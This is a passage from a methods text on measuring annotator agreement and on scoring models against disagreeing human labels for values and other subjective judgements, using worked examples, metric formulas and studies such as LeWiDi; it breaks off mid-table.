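Some researchers consider this unfair to rare labels and report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa instead. For a yes/no question, it fixes chance agreement at one half, which reduces the formula to $2p_o-1$. Both values in the table would then score 0.96. But this adjustment hides the annotators' disagreement about the rare value, which both marked in only ten of the 30 arguments where at least one did.

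Kraus and Kroll report a starker case, in which two programs that flagged controversial questions served as the annotators. The programs agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Both programs flagged only 64 of the 1,075 questions that at least one flagged. The adjusted kappa would be 0.74, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted to find controversial questions. For a rare value, it helps to report how many texts at least one annotator marked and how many of those the others also marked.

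### How two value datasets got their labels

For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 American presidential election. Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled them, at least three per tweet. They looked for the virtue and the vice of each moral foundation, such as care and harm, or marked the tweet as non-moral. The annotators trained repeatedly, and early on they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But the researchers also told them not to take shortcuts that raised agreement at the expense of their own judgement, because too much pressure to agree could suppress natural variation.

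The researchers merged the labels by majority vote and counted ties as a yes, so two votes were enough whether a tweet had three annotators or four. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of seeing loyalty in a tweet, the tweet will get that label 22% of the time with three annotators and 35% of the time with four. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, while all the hurricane tweets had three. Some of the measured difference in moral content between these topics may therefore come from the number of annotators.

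Hoover and colleagues describe Fleiss' kappa as relatively low for all the labels, which they expected because moral content was rare. They describe the adjusted kappas as reasonably high, while *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) calls them "relatively medium". For a sample of 4,191 hurricane tweets, *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) reports adjusted kappas from "moderate" to "almost perfect", on a widely used scale where "almost perfect" starts at 0.81. These descriptions mean little for rare labels, because two annotators who each marked a random 5% of tweets would agree on 90.5% of them, for an adjusted kappa of 0.81.

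Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, calculated alpha for the same corpus and found low to moderate agreement, with lower values for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. They take this as a sign that the first three are more subjective. But these are the three rarest foundations in the corpus, so rarity may explain part of the difference.

For each of the 4,780 new arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues paid three crowdworkers to answer 54 yes/no questions, one for each value, which came to 774,360 answers. The other half of the dataset came from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), which had used the same procedure. Mirzakhmedova's team merged the answers with MACE, a program that estimates each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement and gives reliable annotators more weight.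 MACE assumes that every question has one correct answer. This works well against people who click at random, but someone who consistently interprets values differently from the others will also look unreliable and lose influence.

The researchers then checked 727 arguments themselves and changed labels where they thought it necessary. The 727 included the arguments for which MACE's results were split about 50:50, so some of the most disputed labels reflect the researchers' judgement more than the crowdworkers'.

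Homayounirad and colleagues examined the separate answers of four of these crowdworkers, who disagreed more often about achievement than about dependability (being responsible and loyal). Label frequency can't fully explain this difference. Achievement is more common than dependability, which gives annotators more chances to disagree about it, but they disagreed less about universalism, which is also common. The researchers suggest that achievement depends more on personal experience and individual goals.

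### Five sources of disagreement

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, and researchers should handle each differently. They should exclude a careless annotator and give a confused one a better definition, but an annotator who sees the text differently may be supplying the information the researchers want.

| Source of disagreement | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
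| Carelessness | Attention checks | An annotator fails questions that anyone paying attention would get right |
| Misunderstood definition | Training items | An annotator gets texts wrong that the definition clearly settles |
| Ambiguous text | Repeat labelling by the same person | Several annotators change their own answers on the same text |
| Different readings of the value | Written reasons | Annotators understand the text alike but mean different things by the value |
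| Different personal values | Comparison across items | An annotator differs from others in the same way on many texts, in line with their own values |

**Carelessness** is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and included one control question with an obvious answer. Six people failed it. Agreement among the other 80 was still low, with an alpha of 0.21. A single control question misses some careless people, because someone clicking at random among three options would pass a third of the time. At that rate, about three careless people remained among the 80, too few to explain such low agreement.

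**Misunderstood definitions** show up when annotators practise on texts with known answers. In the energy survey, for example, "the municipality should take charge" has to count as leadership, and an annotator who misses it needs the definition explained again. Training should include only texts whose answer is clear from the definition. If researchers also use disputed texts and reject everyone who disagrees with them, they will end up with annotators who share their opinions. Annotators' comments can also reveal unclear definitions. Kiesel and colleagues asked their crowdworkers which values were missing from their list and received 48 suggestions, such as "be fair" and "be modern". The list already covered most of them, so the researchers concluded that the descriptions needed to be fuller.

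The same person may answer differently on different days when a text is ambiguous. Researchers test this by giving annotators some of the texts again after a delay, without showing them their earlier answers. If one evaluator in the energy survey changed as many of her own answers as the other evaluator disagreed with, their disagreement would be poor evidence of a lasting difference between them. Changed answers also help to separate ambiguity from carelessness. A text is probably ambiguous if many people change their answers on it, and a person who changes answers on many texts is probably careless or unsure of the task.

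In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing the better of the two. Annotators' own preferences in the two formats matched on 60% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Different annotators judging in the same format had a kappa of about 0.40, so annotators agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. Repeating the identical question would probably give higher self-agreement, since some of the changes must come from switching formats.

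The same experiment suggests that a single disagreement between two annotators is weak evidence that a text is ambiguous. Few of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only 0.2. With two annotators per item, some of this mismatch is bound to be chance.

**Different readings of a value** are hard to see from labels alone. Suppose two annotators read a resident's remark about dreading the winter bill, and only one marks cost-effectiveness. If the first writes "cheaper for households" and the second "this value is about spending public money well", they understand the resident the same way but disagree about what the value means. Homayounirad and colleagues point to two existing ways to tell such differences from noise: checking whether annotators' explanations are valid and letting annotators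 discuss their labels. However, people can invent a plausible reason after the fact, and someone has to judge which reasons are acceptable. Written reasons also take time, so it makes sense to request them mainly for disputed texts.

Different personal values should make an annotator differ from the others in a consistent direction. Ren and colleagues tested for this in the Twitter corpus by training a language model to predict each annotator's labels on unseen tweets. The language model reached an average F1 of 62.6 out of 100 without knowing who the annotator was, 66.8 with a few numbers for each annotator's general tendency to use each label, and 72.8 with a more detailed model of each annotator. Random mistakes would not help predict labels on new tweets, so at least part of the disagreement was systematic.

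But a consistent difference need not come from the annotator's values. Two annotators in the corpus tended to mark nothing for either care or fairness, perhaps because they needed more evidence than the others, like Kaptein's annotators who waited until they were 90% sure. Another two leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness, which general caution cannot explain. One of them might hold different views about fairness, or might have consistently misunderstood the definition.

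To connect such patterns with personal values, researchers have to measure the annotators' values separately. Hoover and colleagues gave their annotators a questionnaire about moral values, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to the answers. Even with the answers, the data could have supported only tentative conclusions, because there were only 13 annotators and ten of them placed themselves on the liberal side. Demographic information is not a good substitute. *That is Unacceptable* measured its annotators' moral profiles and found no significant relationship between those profiles and traits such as gender and age.

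### Instructions can produce agreement

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own opinions, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a standard. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

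| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: does it meet the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control: the prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

People were randomly assigned to groups and labeled the same posts, so the instructions caused the difference. The detailed guidelines were what raised agreement, since the control group, which was asked about "criteria" and given a short definition, showed no increase. People in that group seem to have relied on their own opinions. Many value datasets give annotators little more than a short definition of each value. If the same is true of values as of hate speech, the labels in these datasets reflect annotators' opinions more than the application of a rule.

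Discussion can have a similar effect to guidelines. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) studied the values in data that companies use to train chatbots on human preferences. After several rounds of extensive discussion and practice labelling together, five researchers independently labelled the same 200 items. They reached an alpha of 0.85, well above the energy survey annotators' average kappa of 0.42. *Value Imprint* concluded that several people can apply the labels consistently once they understand the list of values.

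That conclusion is fair as a claim about consistency. The five researchers may have agreed because the categories fit the data well, or because they had settled the difficult cases among themselves. Their most common label, "information seeking", covered 37% of all items. A team could learn to recognise requests for information almost perfectly without establishing that people who ask for information are expressing a value. New annotators who had read the definitions but missed the researchers' discussions would provide a harder test. If they agreed much less, the original consistency depended on understandings that were not in the definitions.

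A simple rule can raise agreement while making labels less valid. Suppose annotators of the energy survey had to mark cost-effectiveness whenever a resident mentioned money. They would agree almost perfectly, but they would also give that label to a resident who wrote that money should not decide the matter. Kraus and Kroll describe a real case in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles classified violence on television and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Annotators can also agree about how some other group would answer and all be wrong.

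### When a fixed standard is appropriate

Prescriptive labelling still suits some purposes. Röttger and colleagues consider neither prescriptive nor descriptive labelling better in general, and give the example of a social-media company that has to apply its content policy in the same way to everyone, whatever its annotators think of the policy. People can also read a written standard and object to it, whereas the assumptions behind a crowd's opinions are harder to see. Some studies of values need a fixed standard too. A municipality that wants to know whether residents mention costs more often than they did five years ago needs one definition of cost-effectiveness for both years, even if some residents would define it differently.

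The purpose of the labels also determines what low agreement means. When annotators are supposed to apply a fixed standard, low agreement calls for action because either they misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. When researchers ask for opinions, Röttger and colleagues argue, agreement can at most measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data. The low agreement that Epstein and colleagues report on social-media posts is therefore not a defect in itself.

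Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that fall in between, because these neither record a clear range of opinions nor apply one standard. The Twitter corpus is open to this criticism because its annotators had to aim for consistency and also follow their own judgement. When two of them disagree, it is unclear whether one made a mistake. Hoover and colleagues could reply that recognising moral language takes both training and personal judgement, and that strict rules would have produced agreement but made the labels less realistic. This is a reasonable defence of their instructions, but merging the labels by majority vote afterwards is harder to defend, because it removes the variation that the instructions were meant to protect. Ren and colleagues could still study that variation because the corpus includes the separate labels.

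## Scoring a method when the annotators disagree

Researchers who keep every annotator's labels can score models in several ways, and these scores may rank the models differently. Suppose ten annotators read a resident's answer in an energy survey, and six say it expresses security. Model A gives a probability of 0.95 that the answer expresses security, and model B gives 0.60. Both models are right by majority vote, but A's probability implies that almost every annotator would see security in the answer, while B's matches the annotators' split.

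### F1 against the majority label

Most tests turn the annotators' votes into a majority label and the model's probability into a yes or no, usually with a cut at 0.5. For a single value, F1 is then

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of texts that both the model and the majority label mark with the value, $FP$ the number that only the model marks, and $FN$ the number that only the majority label marks. Texts that neither marks do not affect F1, so a model cannot do well on a rare value by always answering no.

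Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual values, while micro-F1 pools the counts across values first, which gives common values more weight. In the data that *Beyond Independent Labels* uses, 8.6% of sentences express societal security and only 0.24% express humility. A test set of 14,569 sentences would contain about 1,250 examples of societal security and 35 of humility. Both values would count equally towards macro-F1, so a few lucky guesses about humility could change which model scores higher.

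Models A and B get the same F1 on the resident's answer, because a 6–4 split counts the same as a 10–0 vote. The majority label can also omit every value the annotators saw. If four of ten see security, four see benevolence and four see self-direction, no value has a majority, and a model that finds no values gets a perfect result on that text. F1 against the majority label suits tasks where labels follow a fixed standard and several votes mainly help catch mistakes.

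### Scores against soft labels

A soft label keeps the split, here 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. Cross-entropy compares it with the model's probabilities:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who gave answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's probability for that answer. Model A scores −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 1.23 and model B scores 0.67, where lower is better. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from the four annotators who did not see security, because A gave their answer a probability of 0.05. If the models were scored against the majority label instead, A would do better, with 0.05 against B's 0.51.

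Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate an average. If A had predicted 0.999, its score would have been 2.76. The lowest possible score also depends on how much the annotators disagree, so a perfect prediction on a divided text can get a higher, and therefore worse, score than a mediocre one on a clear text. A perfect prediction on a 6–4 split scores 0.67, while a prediction of 0.60 scores 0.51 when all ten annotators see security.

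Subtracting the lowest possible score solves the second problem and gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0.56 for A and 0 for B. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses it in place of expected calibration error, a common measure of whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies. Calibration error covers only the model's top answer. If B gave the majority label 0.60 on every text with a 6–4 split, its top answer would match the majority every time, so B would look underconfident even though it predicted the split correctly.

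**Manhattan distance** adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions, $\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$. It is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for A and 0 for B, and cannot exceed 2. Half the distance is the share of annotators who would have to change their answer to match the prediction, which is 35% for A. But this measure treats every wrong answer as equally wrong. If all the annotators rate a text 2 out of 6 for security, predictions of 3 and 6 are both at the maximum distance.

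**Wasserstein distance** avoids this by multiplying each share that has to move by how far it moves along the scale. The model that predicts 3 scores 1, and the model that predicts 6 scores 4. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) points out that for yes/no questions it ranks models exactly as Manhattan distance does. The maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so researchers cannot directly compare results from a six-point scale with results from an eleven-point one.

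Schwartz's values have no order from low to high, but their positions on the circle can supply the distances. *Beyond Independent Labels* spaces the 19 values evenly and measures the shorter way round, so neighbours are 0.11 apart and the most distant values 0.95. It uses these distances to check whether a model's false positives lie far from the values that annotators marked. A Wasserstein score could use the same distances, so that confusing tradition with conformity would count as a small error and confusing it with stimulation as a large one. This makes sense only if the circle describes how people read texts as well as how they rank their own values. Someone who writes about a conflict between tradition and excitement expresses two opposed values, and missing one of them is not a small error.

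**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares both distributions with their midpoint, $m=\frac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1, and it stays finite even if a model gives an answer zero probability. Model A scores 0.14. Some papers, such as *SHALA-LLM* (2026), report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.37 for Model A. Readers need to know which measure a paper reports before they compare its results with another paper's.

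Divergences can make a poor prediction look good. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, give the example of annotators who split evenly and a model that predicts 20% and 80%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is below 0.1, although the distributions overlap by only 70%. They propose a soft version of F1 that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{soft }F_1=\frac{2\sum_{i,k}\min(p_{ik},q_{ik})}{\sum_{i,k}(p_{ik}+q_{ik})}$$

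Here $p_{ik}$ is the share of annotators who saw value $k$ in text $i$, and $q_{ik}$ is the model's prediction of that share. If every share is 0 or 1, the formula gives ordinary micro-F1.

| Score on the resident's answer | Best possible | Model A (0.95) | Model B (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | correct | correct | correct |
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
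| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Soft F1 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

### Several values in one text

A text often expresses more than one value, so the annotators' shares need not add up to 1. For example, six of the ten annotators may see security, five benevolence and four self-direction. The usual solution is to treat each value as a separate yes/no question. Ohman and Koufakou (2026) do this for emotions in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*. Three annotators labelled 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions each. To score a model, Ohman and Koufakou calculated the cross-entropy for each emotion separately, then averaged the results.

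In their data, agreement between annotators depends heavily on how blanks are treated. One annotator labelled only 184 sentences. When the researchers counted this annotator's blanks as "no", macro-F1 agreement with each of the other two was about 0.08. On the 184 sentences alone, it was between 0.38 and 0.40. They therefore treated blanks as missing and divided the votes by the number of annotators who had given the sentence at least one emotion. But annotators could also choose "no emotion", and this rule appears to exclude those answers too. If two people see fear and a third deliberately marks no emotion, the share for fear should be two thirds, not 1. The same mistake would be serious for values, since about half the sentences in *Beyond Independent Labels* express no value.

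Averaging over many values can also make a useless model look good. Suppose there are 20 values, and six of ten annotators see security in a text, but nobody sees any other value. A model that always predicts 0 for every value has a Manhattan distance of 1.2 on security and 0 on the other 19, for an average of 0.06. Its soft F1 is 0, because soft F1 ignores values that no annotator sees and the model predicts as 0.

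A score that treats each value separately cannot show which values annotators see together. If half the annotators see both security and benevolence and half see neither, each value has a share of 0.5. The shares are the same if half see only security and half see only benevolence. Researchers who want to distinguish these cases have to score combinations of values as well.

### Scores for individual annotators

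A soft label describes a group without showing who gave which answer. To measure how well a model predicts each person's labels, researchers can calculate F1 separately for each annotator and average the results. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone will be wrong about at least four of the ten annotators on the resident's answer, however good its probabilities are. To do better, it has to predict yes for some annotators and no for others.

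An average can still hide annotators whose judgements the model predicts poorly. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports the average F1 for the 10% of annotators for whom the model does worst. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. A model trained on all the available judgements of whether a chatbot's replies were safe scored 0.59 against the majority label, 0.37 for the average annotator and 0.12 for that 10%.

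These scores can also rank models differently. In the same experiments, a model trained on every label in the Twitter corpus had the highest F1 against the majority label for care (0.81) but the lowest average F1 per annotator (0.51). A model trained on the labels of selected annotators scored slightly lower against the majority (0.79) and much higher per annotator (0.62).

The worst-served score needs many labels from each person. On one hate-speech task, almost every method that van der Meer and colleagues tried got exactly 0 on this score. About 8,000 people had labelled 50,000 comments, with three labels per comment, so each person had on average about two labels in the test set. A model that missed both would score 0 for that person, and this evidently happened for more than a tenth of the annotators.

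Choosing the worst-served people after seeing the scores also exaggerates how badly the model serves them. Suppose 100 annotators have 20 test labels each, and a model has a 70% chance of predicting any label correctly, whoever gave it. The ten lowest scores would average little more than 50% by chance alone. Researchers can avoid this by using half of each person's labels to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to score the model on them. They also have to remove careless annotators first, because a model should not have to imitate them. Ohman and Koufakou, for example, concluded that their annotator with 184 labels had not engaged much with the task.

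### How high a score can be

Low agreement between people limits how well any model can do, so researchers often compare a model with a human baseline. The most common baseline is how well a randomly chosen person's ratings match another person's. By classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, this is a low standard.

Suppose each person's rating of a text is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part. Assume that the personal parts are unrelated to the shared part and to each other, and that each part varies equally for everyone. If $V_S$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the shared and personal parts, the correlation between two people's ratings is

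$$r=\frac{V_S}{V_S+V_P}$$

The best single prediction for everyone is the shared part itself. Its correlation with one person's ratings is

$$\frac{V_S}{\sqrt{V_S}\,\sqrt{V_S+V_P}}=\sqrt{r}$$

If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.20, the best single set of predictions for everyone correlates with each annotator's ratings at √0.20, or about 0.45. Another annotator's ratings do worse because they include a personal component that doesn't help predict anyone else's. A model that reaches 0.30 therefore scores 50% higher than another annotator would, but only two thirds as high as the best single set of predictions.

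Not all of these assumptions are necessary. If people fall into camps, a single prediction for everyone still can't reach an average correlation above 0.45 when there are many people, but a separate prediction for each camp can. With two equal camps whose members correlate at 0.40 with each other and not at all with the other camp, the average correlation between people is still about 0.20, but a prediction for one camp can reach an average correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63, with its members. If a model predicts each person separately, the only limit is how consistently that person would rate the same texts again.

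The calculation also assumes ordinary correlations over a common set of texts. Epstein and colleagues instead calculated rank correlations across the 19 values within each post. They found a correlation of 0.201 between two people and 0.260 between one person and the rounded average of the others. With five other raters, the usual number in their study, the same theory predicts about 0.33 for the second correlation. The rounding and the many ratings tied at zero may explain why the observed correlation is lower, so 0.45 is only a rough guide to the limit for their data.

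For soft labels, the corresponding baseline is the divergence between two groups of annotators. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.35 between humans over ten splits. The divergence from the human labels was 0.39 for a combination of several language models, 0.47 to 0.50 for single models, and 0.69 for random answers. The combined models did almost as well as people by this measure. But small groups from the same population differ by chance, so this baseline is also easy to approach.

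The number of annotators also limits how well even a perfect model can score. If 60% of a population would see security in a text and five randomly chosen people label it, the share who see it will be 60% only about 35% of the time, and 40% or 80% about half the time. A model that predicted the true 60% would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from such samples, or 0.24 with ten people. A distance that looks large may therefore be due mostly to the small sample.

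### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

The Learning With Disagreements competitions (LeWiDi) have tried out many of these scores on shared data. The first, in 2021, combined six datasets of texts and images, but only the one on humour was subjective. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which used only subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misogyny, and scored models by cross-entropy and F1. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which dropped both scores. Teams were asked to predict either the soft label for each text or each annotator's own label.

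None of the four datasets is about values, but they cover the kinds of label that value researchers collect.

| Dataset | Question | Texts | Annotators | Soft-label distance: best team / baseline | Error on individual labels: best team / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic is the reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 872 | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony | Is the reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
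| Paraphrase | Do two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 | 0.98 / 3.23 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Inference | Does a statement follow from a text, contradict it or neither? (several answers allowed) | 500 | 4 | 0.23 / 0.60 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

The baseline gives every text the most common answer or distribution in the training data. To score predicted distributions, the organisers used Wasserstein distance on the two datasets with rating scales and Manhattan distance on the other two. To score predictions of individual labels, they used the share of wrong predictions or, on rating scales, the average distance from the annotator's rating as a fraction of the scale.

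Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The overall winner in both tasks, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets whose annotators often disagreed, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it gave the model as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit. DeMeVa came second by giving a language model ten well-chosen examples per annotator. The third team, twinhter, used a much smaller model that learned from pairs of a text and an annotator. All three teams predicted the individual labels first, then added them up to get the soft labels. This suggests that predicting individuals can also be a good way to predict a group.

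Success depended heavily on the number of annotators. On irony, only the winner was significantly better at predicting individual labels than always giving the most common answer, and by less than three percentage points. Twinhter was far better than the baseline on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything. These people had also explained their labels in writing, and all three leading teams used the explanations. An explanation can reveal the label, so a test on values without explanations would probably give weaker results. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, which a municipality or a social-media company would usually need.

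The choice of score also influenced how teams trained their models. The team PromotionGo trained its model to minimise the same absolute differences that Manhattan distance measures, and tied for first place on the irony soft labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) recommends adding scores that none of the compared models was trained on, such as entropy correlation, which tests whether a model is most uncertain about the texts on which annotators disagree most. Entropy correlation is a poor score by itself because it ignores which label the model favours. If 60% of annotators chose one label and 40% chose the other, a model that reversed those proportions would have exactly the right uncertainty but favour the minority's label.

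### Do soft scores measure good decisions?

Kang and Mussmann (2026) object in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* that soft scores measure how well a model's probabilities match the annotators' votes, not how good its decisions are. Models A and B both decide that the resident's answer expresses security, so someone who only uses the decisions has no reason to prefer B. A soft score can even favour a worse decision. A model that gives security a probability of 0.49 would decide that the answer does not express it, contrary to six of the ten annotators, but its cross-entropy of 0.70 is much better than A's 1.23.

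Their alternative is normalized excess cost, which gives more weight to errors on clear cases:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{\sum_i|\Delta_i|\,[\text{wrong on }i]}{\sum_i|\Delta_i|},\qquad \Delta_i=\ln\frac{\text{yes votes}+1}{\text{no votes}+1}$$

The bracket is 1 if the model contradicts the majority on text $i$ and 0 otherwise. A mistake on a 6–4 split has a cost of ln(7/5) = 0.34, and one on a 10–0 vote has a cost of ln 11 = 2.40, about seven times as much. In a large collection of online comments that annotators labelled as toxic or not, a simple model made errors on 5.3% of them but had an excess cost of only 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that divided the annotators.

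There is evidence that the two kinds of score can diverge. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared models trained on single labels with models trained on an expert's soft labels for manuscript pages. Training on soft labels brought the models' predictions significantly closer to the expert's but did not significantly change accuracy. Ohman and Koufakou similarly found that training on hard labels could give the best F1, while training on soft labels made predictions better reflect the annotators' variation.

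One reply is that matching the distribution is sometimes the whole task. A municipality that wants to report how many residents read a proposal as a threat to their security needs the 60% figure, and A's 95% would mislead it. Probabilities also matter when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose a website labels posts with values, and showing a reader a label she disagrees with does four times as much harm as omitting one she agrees with. The website should show a label only if more than 80% of readers would see the value. Using A's estimate, it would show the label, which does 4 × 4 = 16 units of harm to the four annotators who don't see the value. Using B's, it would omit the label, which does 6 units of harm to the six who do.

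Kurniawan and colleagues provide some evidence that experts care about distributions too. They showed practising lawyers descriptions of legal problems, each with two label distributions, one from other lawyers and one predicted by a model, and asked which was more accurate. Across models, how often the lawyers chose the model's distribution correlated at 0.69 with the score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.61 with soft F1, 0.44 with ordinary micro-F1 and −0.20 with entropy correlation. With only about 25 models, the differences among the three positive figures are uncertain. The study also only partly answers the objection, because the lawyers judged distributions rather than decisions.

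One drawback of using excess cost for values is that it gives little weight to divided texts, where minorities differ from the majority, so a model could ignore a minority with almost no penalty. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses a compromise that scores decisions but counts every vote, by calculating F1 from fractional counts. If a model labels a text "yes" and the annotators split 6–4 in favor, it gets 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. A and B still tie, as they should if only their decisions matter, but neither gets full credit for an answer that four annotators reject.

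The choice of score depends on what the labels describe and how people will use the results. For rankings of values, the Kemeny distance used in the Dutch survey can replace F1.

| Target of the label | Score | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own values | F1 against the author's own labels, or Kemeny distance from her own ranking | An informed outsider's labels or ranking |
| One reader's perception | F1 or error rate per annotator, with the mean of the worst-served 10% | The best single answer for everyone, and the reader's own consistency |
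| The spread of perceptions in a group | Manhattan distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence; Wasserstein distance for rating scales; soft F1 for many rare values | A second sample from the same group |
| A fixed coding standard | F1 for each value against checked labels, with macro-F1 | A trained coder who did not help to set the labels |
| A yes/no decision that affects a group | Normalized excess cost, or F1 from fractional votes, with costs set in advance | The majority's decision, or the least costly one if mistakes differ in cost |

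## Testing predictions of how each person reads a text

When readers disagree, no single answer can match them all, so some researchers train models to predict how a particular person will read a text. Epstein and colleagues did this for the values people see in social-media posts.

### How people rated the posts

The posts came from the feeds of 281 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that copied what X showed them. Because a random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer values, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, rate the posts roughly, and used these ratings to pick posts for every value. The 5,211 selected posts probably express more values than an ordinary feed does.

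Each of 1,079 Americans then rated 30 posts, for a total of 32,370 annotations. Each annotation consists of 19 ratings from 0 to 6, one for each of Schwartz's narrower values. The median number of raters per post was six. To save time, raters first marked which broad groups of values were present in a post, then rated the narrower values only in those groups. If a rater overlooked a group, every value in it was rated zero.

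Before rating, everyone practised on four invented posts with obvious values and could not continue until they had chosen the right answers. They then took an entry test with four clear-cut posts, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than two right. This test was lenient, because someone guessing would pass 69% of the time if the items were in effect yes/no questions. It also covered only two of the 19 values. Still, the practice makes it less likely that agreement was low just because people hadn't learned the definitions.

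Some raters explained their answers, and their comments suggest another cause of disagreement. One post reported that a solar storm was about to reach the Earth. One rater praised the post for informing people, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights. The researchers inferred that the first rater saw care in the post and the second saw humility and appreciation of nature. But the first rater was judging the act of posting, and the second was judging the event it described. Epstein and colleagues treat such differences as differences of perspective, although the instructions could have told raters which to judge. A personalised model would learn both differences in outlook and differences in how people understood the question, without distinguishing the two.

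### Twenty-five questions for each rater

The personalised model starts from the same prediction of the consensus for everyone, then adjusts it to each person. To predict the consensus, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the rounded average ratings of 600 posts. They chose the posts with the most agreement among raters from a set of 1,000, each rated by more than six people.

To adjust the predictions, the researchers needed some information about each person. At the end of the survey, everyone therefore answered the same 25 calibration questions, such as how far the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. The researchers had chosen these questions in a pilot study:

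1. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave ratings for 570 pairs of a post and a value.
2. They subtracted each pair's average rating, which left only the differences between people.
3. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns behind most of the variation in a table of numbers. One such pattern might be that people who see tradition in religious posts also see caring in them.
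4. For each of the 25 strongest patterns, they turned the pair that was most closely connected with it into a question.

The 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the differences between people in the pilot. However, the strongest 25 would account for more than half of the variation even if everyone had answered at random, because the differences among 51 people can contain at most 50 independent patterns. The need for so many patterns suggests that readers do not fall into a few types.

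The adjustment uses 19 random forests, one per value. Each forest averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. It takes the consensus predictions for a post and one person's 25 answers, and predicts that person's rating for one value. The researchers trained the forests on ratings of 3,000 posts and tested them on 1,496 others.

Four of the questions are about caring, and none is about humility or dependability. Yet the forests' predictions differed most from the consensus prediction for humility, by an average of 0.77 points, followed by caring and dependability at 0.66. Any personal adjustment for humility must therefore have come from people's answers about other values. The forests may, for example, have learned that some people give high ratings in general.

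Epstein and colleagues also write that the questions do not rely on sensitive personal attributes. The questions do not ask about these attributes directly, but several of the posts are about Jesus, Palestine or support for Donald Trump, so a company that stored the answers might be able to infer users' religion or politics.

### What the correlations show

For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a person's 19 ratings and each alternative in the table, then averaged across posts.

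| Compared with a person's own ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
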